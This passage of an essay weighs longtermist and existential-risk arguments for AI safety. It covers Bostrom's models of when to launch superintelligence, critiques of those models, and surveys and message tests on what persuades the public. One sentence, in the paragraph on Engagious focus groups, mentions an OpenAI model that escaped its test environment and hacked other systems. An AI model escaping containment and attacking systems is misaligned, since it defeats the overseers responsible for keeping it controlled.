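Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify preventing catastrophes without longtermism. They also argue that democracies can't base policy on the usual longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They want governments to fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever their citizens would willingly fund for the sake of future generations.

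An example from Yglesias shows how extreme the sacrifices could be. Suppose that killing half of humanity would lower the chance of extinction from climate change from 0.001% to 0.0001%. With 50 quadrillion future lives at stake, this would save an expected 450 billion lives and kill 4 billion people, so a simple longtermist calculation would favor it. Ord doesn't think caring about extinction requires accepting that conclusion. He argues that on many moral views, it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity for good, and worth much extra effort to avoid.

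### Bostrom's calculation

These calculations all count the dangers of AI but leave out its possible benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier papers helped found longtermism, includes the benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He leaves out everyone not yet born and exotic questions such as whether we live in a simulation, and he doesn't present the analysis as his complete moral view.

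In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it now with a risk x of disaster gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

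A 97% risk is the point at which average life expectancy is the same either way. Bostrom told a commenter that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable. The model compares launching now with never launching, so it can't show that launching now is better than waiting ten years for a safer system. It also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

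The commenter's more troubling objection was that the model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a bargain in which 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would think the bargain monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that his later models include some of what this one leaves out.

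In those models, people can delay launching superintelligence while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk shrinks at a rate r, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is just under 19%. Once the risk falls below that threshold, more people would die during another year of waiting than the extra research would save.

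The table shows how long he would wait at that rate of progress, with each row adding an assumption to the one above.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less each year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
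| Extra years matter less to those who have many | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Some of these delays are probably too short. If people have 40 years left on average, it doesn't follow that one in 40 dies each year, because most deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.8% a year. Using that rate instead of 2.5%, the model in the first row would wait about 11 years at a 20% risk, not eight months. (The rate will rise as the present population ages, so the right answer is somewhat lower.)

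Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and later slows down. In these models, the best policy is usually to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. If tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on the results. He would also wait longer if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, since fewer people would die during the wait. The economist Charles Jones found something similar in a 2024 model of how long to run an AI that raises growth but might kill everyone. By Bostrom's summary, the model's planner accepts far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

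Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, called the attitude of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reckless. He thinks most people don't care only about their own wellbeing, and would find it absurd to be asked what risk of apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A commenter on the paper's forum version added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a more complicated morality, and that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

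The critics are probably right about what people want. But this makes the paper a useful test of the view that only living people count, because in the paper that view leads to conclusions that many of its supporters won't like.

### Making AI safer and making it later

Alexander argues for making AI safer, and Bostrom's assumptions strengthen his argument. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.4 years to average life expectancy if people have 40 years to lose, and 14 years if they have 1,400. The prospect of very long lives therefore makes safety research 35 times as valuable, provided the research doesn't delay anything.

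About 62 million people die each year, so on these assumptions delaying AI by a year is worth it only if the delay cuts the risk by at least roughly 0.8 percentage points. Someone who gives equal weight to 50 quadrillion future people would accept the same delay for a cut of about one in a billion. Two people could therefore agree completely about the danger and about funding safety research, but disagree about whether to pause AI development.

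MacAskill anticipated this in his 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, where he warned that people who worry about AI only for the sake of the living might notice how much they stand to gain from it, decide that the risk is small by comparison, and try to speed up AI development.

### Choices that change once future people count

Suppose a shelter could keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of killing everyone else. It would save 100 present lives on average. GiveWell's charities could save as many for $450,000, far less than the shelter would cost. But if the survivors could rebuild, a longtermist would think the shelter worth almost any price. Shulman and Thornley mention that governments could build self-sustaining underground colonies only at extreme cost to people now alive. One reader pointed out that islands can be an exception, because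 preparing an island for a catastrophe also protects everyone who already lives there.

Parfit's comparison between killing most people and killing everyone also affects which danger to work on. In the 2022 debate, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggested that the worst engineered pandemic might kill 99.99% of humanity, while a hostile AI would kill everyone. The pandemic would leave about 800,000 people to start again. To a longtermist, those survivors are a strong reason to put AI ahead of pandemics, but someone who counts only the living should see almost no difference between the two disasters. Alexander's "extra bad" principle puts him on the longtermist's side here.

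MacAskill worries that people could keep control of AI and then use it to lock in bad values forever. He thinks the future could lose a large share of its value this way, even if nobody is killed.

Longtermists also have to care about what happens after the present danger has passed. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in this century and in every later one. On average it will survive four centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. If the risk were still 20% this century but only 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 800 centuries to 1,000. People now alive would benefit almost equally in both cases, but a longtermist would value the second gain 200 times as much. For longtermists, keeping the risk low afterwards may therefore matter more than getting through this century.

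A high risk of extinction may also make people less willing to reduce it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who care about their descendants and finds that they discount the future more heavily as extinction becomes more likely, so they invest less in preventing it. In many models, parents who might die young still have reason to invest for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. The paper recommends binding international agreements to counteract this impatience, and international coordination on AI safety.

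## Which case for AI safety persuades people? Surveys, message tests and practice

Alexander recommended his pitch because he thought it would work on people who aren't philosophers. In his comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill answered that nobody can judge this by reflection alone. People who have lived with an idea for years forget how it sounds to a newcomer, and small changes of wording can greatly change the reaction. Few people object to caring about "future generations", for example, but caring about "the unborn" sounds like a position on abortion.

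MacAskill suspected that longtermism was, if anything, the more persuasive case. He cited message tests on the educated public by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. By his account, longtermism and existential risk did about equally well. The three best messages were that the pandemic showed why we should prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future, that a threat may be unlikely in any one year but worryingly likely within the lives of your children and grandchildren, and that we should seek a good future for the generations after our grandchildren. However, when people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this result was very informative.

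A reader replied that the first two messages are mostly about risk, and suspected that the third did well because it is about "ensuring" a good future. This seems right. The first mentions humanity's long-term future, but only as something that pandemics and other risks could threaten, and the other two concern only the next few generations. The results are weak evidence that people like the idea of caring about the next 500 million years. But they don't support Alexander's pitch either, since none of the messages mentions AI or the possibility that the listener might die.

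### Later tests

Rethink Priorities published fuller results in November 2024 in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. About 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several causes and ideas, and rated each from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). AI safety averaged 6.00, reducing global catastrophic risk 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. On these figures, about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism also did worst among about 2,100 Americans, whether they saw only the names, only the descriptions or both. The description they read was of the weaker form of longtermism, which MacAskill prefers to promote.

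These were pilot studies, and Rethink warned readers not to rely on them too much. The description of longtermism was abstract, while the one for catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Still, MacAskill was right to distrust armchair guesses about what persuades people. Before publishing, Rethink put six questions about the results on Manifold, a prediction market, and the traders got four wrong. They had given a 72% chance that people would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

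People who like "AI safety" may still dislike hearing that AI could kill them. In another Rethink study, about 1,400 Americans read either a mild or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. For AI, the mild description was about research and regulation to make it safe, and the more controversial one was about threats that could cause human extinction. Across the eight causes, people generally liked the more controversial descriptions less.

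A more direct test of the extinction argument produced evidence against Alexander's approach. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, among 1,063 respondents, the dangers of AI to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect stories of extinction to their own lives. Alexander's phrase "you and everyone you know" might help them make that connection, but it would probably also make them more likely to avoid the subject, because it reminds them of their own deaths.

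Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests presenting AI's present dangers before its catastrophic ones. The consultancy tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The story that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are small, but the advice fits a much larger experiment, reported in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. More than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI, and present harms such as bias and disinformation worried them more than future disasters did. Contrary to a common objection to pitches like Alexander's, reading about disasters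 didn't distract them from the present harms.

Alexander also relied on the danger being near, telling readers under 50 that it would come in their lifetimes. An experiment from March 2024 gives some reason to doubt that this helps. Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told people that AI able to take their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told to expect it soon weren't significantly more alarmed than those told to expect it decades later, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People may respond differently to a risk of death than to a risk of unemployment.

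### Believing it and caring about it

Many people already believe Alexander's message that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

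Exactly a quarter of the voters expected AI to end humanity but didn't name it as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI. So about 7% of the voters who expected AI to end humanity made it a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but the difference is small. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

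Some of these beliefs are probably not very firm. In an October 2025 survey covered in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 61% of Americans also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so some people must have thought both outcomes likely. AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but that isn't the scenario that worries AI safety researchers.

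People's numerical estimates show the same gap between belief and priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely humanity was to go extinct this century from any cause. The median answer was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese respondents. Nanda had argued that a 1% risk from AI was enough to justify working on it, and about three-quarters of each group put the total risk at 1% or more. But the median American said the risk would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

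How highly people prioritize preventing extinction depends a lot on how the question is asked. When the Americans were asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that preventing it should be the very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, below law and order and above transport.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. Before being asked about human extinction, half of a group of 1,000 considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median probability at which people would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how they ranked it against healthcare, education and three other issues. In a second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their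 priorities didn't change either, and their estimate of the risk was lower than the untrained group's, at 5% compared with 12%.

Alexander hoped the blunt pitch would focus debate on whether we are likely to die soon. These experiments suggest that winning that debate wouldn't be enough to persuade the general public. They provide little evidence about the few people who might change careers.

### Is extinction "extra bad"?

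Alexander treats it as common sense that extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it involves. Most people don't say so unless prompted. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave 1,251 British and 855 American participants a version of Parfit's three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of humanity or everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from nobody to 80% or the step from 80% to everyone was worse. Other participants read a modified version of the story. The table shows how many thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

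| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity reaches a utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think of the victims first and neglect what comes later. People grieve less for zebras, so the deaths distract them less from the long-term loss. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to call extinction the worse step, so others may answer differently after careful thought.

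The results are still awkward for Alexander, because people come closer to his "extra bad" principle after hearing some longtermism. The reminder about a long future is a short version of the longtermist argument, and the description of utopia is a longer one. So he can't easily use the principle to do without longtermism. Of 28 people who had made existential risk their main cause, 24 thought, without any reminder, that extinction was the worse step. They may have chosen the cause because they thought this, or they may have come to think it afterwards.

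Alexander's view that there is nothing praiseworthy in creating happy people may not be common sense either. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and to rate whether adding one more person would make it better or worse. On a scale where 4 meant equally good and 7 much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08. Both scores are about equally far from the middle, so on average people rejected both neutrality about adding people and the view that only misery counts. But when Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average was 4.45, much closer to neutral.

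The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published research, had two experts assess the work by Caviola and colleagues, and its editor David Reinstein summarized their views. Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the main result, because people might change their answers if they saw that those answers implied, for instance, the repugnant conclusion. The other reviewer, who was anonymous, noted that in one experiment fewer than half the participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness, and objected to reporting an average of conflicting moral views as what "people believe". In another experiment, participants favoured a higher average even where this led to the sadistic conclusion, as Alexander's first rule did.

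A survey like this can show that a premise isn't widely shared, so that a speaker can't take it for granted, but not that the premise is false. It also can't settle which career someone should choose, since that depends on what the work would achieve and whether the person would be good at it.

### Goals and means

MacAskill had a second argument, which would hold even if the blunt pitch tested better. He gets nervous about promoting anything except what he fundamentally believes or a weaker version of it, because people who have adopted only a means will keep to it when circumstances change. People told to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because each chicken provides so little meat. The 1970s campaigns against nuclear power left environmentalists hostile to what MacAskill considers one of the best clean technologies.

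He saw three ways the extinction pitch could go wrong. One is that people who worry only about survival might neglect the danger that bad values get locked in. Effective altruists, at least, haven't forgotten this danger. In March 2025 their forum spent a week debating whether to concentrate on preventing extinction or on improving the future if we survive, and MacAskill was a guest at its symposium. But they already know the longtermist arguments, so the debate is little evidence of how people think when they have heard only that AI might kill them.

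MacAskill also feared that recruits who cared only about the living would become accelerationists. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how such reasoning might go, but it doesn't show that the pitch has turned anyone into an accelerationist. MacAskill called the view common in Silicon Valley in 2022, before the pitch had much time to spread.

His last worry was that AI progress would slow considerably within ten years. If it did, the danger would look remote, the recruits would leave, and whoever had recruited them would look foolish. Instead, AI has so far advanced faster than most people expected in 2022.

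Commenters on *We should say more than x-risk is high* had a similar disagreement. One thought that reducing existential risk is the main reliable way to help the far future, and that ordinary morality already supports it. Another answered that our situation or our priorities could change. Both views are reasonable, and the two commenters agreed that it was good to have people arguing for each.

### What to tell a recruit

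Nanda replied to MacAskill that people have to accept the arguments about AI to work on AI risk, so persuading them of longtermism first only adds a step. He wanted a "broad tent" because a capable researcher who accepts those arguments might still stay away after hearing that the field requires caring about 10^30 future people. He also thought that hardly anyone who accepts the case about AI then picks another problem because they don't care about future generations.

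People who had talked to newcomers disagreed about what worked. One found it much easier to get them to take longtermism seriously than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. Another met many students who seriously doubted longtermism as a philosophy but had no doubts about trying to avoid billions of deaths this century.

Lifland objected that it seemed somewhat dishonest to tell recruits they needn't think about future people at all, because he estimated that AI work was only roughly level with other causes if future people didn't count. He would mind less if the recruiter admitted that much of the motive was the belief that extinction is extra bad, an admission missing from Alexander's April post. He thought this mattered most for people who would do the research themselves, and was less sure about donors and policymakers.

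Lifland is right if the recruiter claims that AI safety is the best thing anyone could do with a career. But a recruiter can honestly tell an engineer choosing between AI safety and a job in advertising that AI might kill everyone and that more people should try to prevent it, because that engineer isn't comparing AI safety with buying bed nets. Yglesias found the emphasis on careers a bit eccentric, since most people are too old to be choosing one.

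Both pitches may also rest on a mistaken view of why some effective altruists prefer other causes. Alexander thought they were mostly hedging between moral views. A commenter guessed that they demand stronger evidence, and so actually believe GiveWell's charities achieve more per dollar. If the commenter is right, appeals to the year 30,000 or to "you and everyone you know" won't persuade them, but proof that AI safety work succeeds might.

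Lifland's practical advice was similar to Alexander's. He would start with the danger, make clear that it could come soon, and then explain that avoiding it could also give humanity a long future. He saw no need to use the word "longtermism" at the start.

### Practice since 2022

In June 2023 Claire Zabel similarly recommended, in *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world*, that people who recruit for work on existential risk should talk more about that risk and the arrival of transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She also complained that it was increasingly awkward for them to keep using "EAs" or "longtermists" as names for everyone who shared their goals.

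In April 2024 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave Rethink $88,240 to test how the public responds to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* lists the grant under a programme called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so the funder was already using "global catastrophic risk" in a programme name when Rethink's respondents turned out to like the phrase. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

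By March 2025, 80,000 Hours was shifting its strategy to focus more on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Alexander's post may not have influenced this shift. ChatGPT came out seven months after he wrote it, and since then career advisers have hardly needed arguments about the far future to bring up AI.
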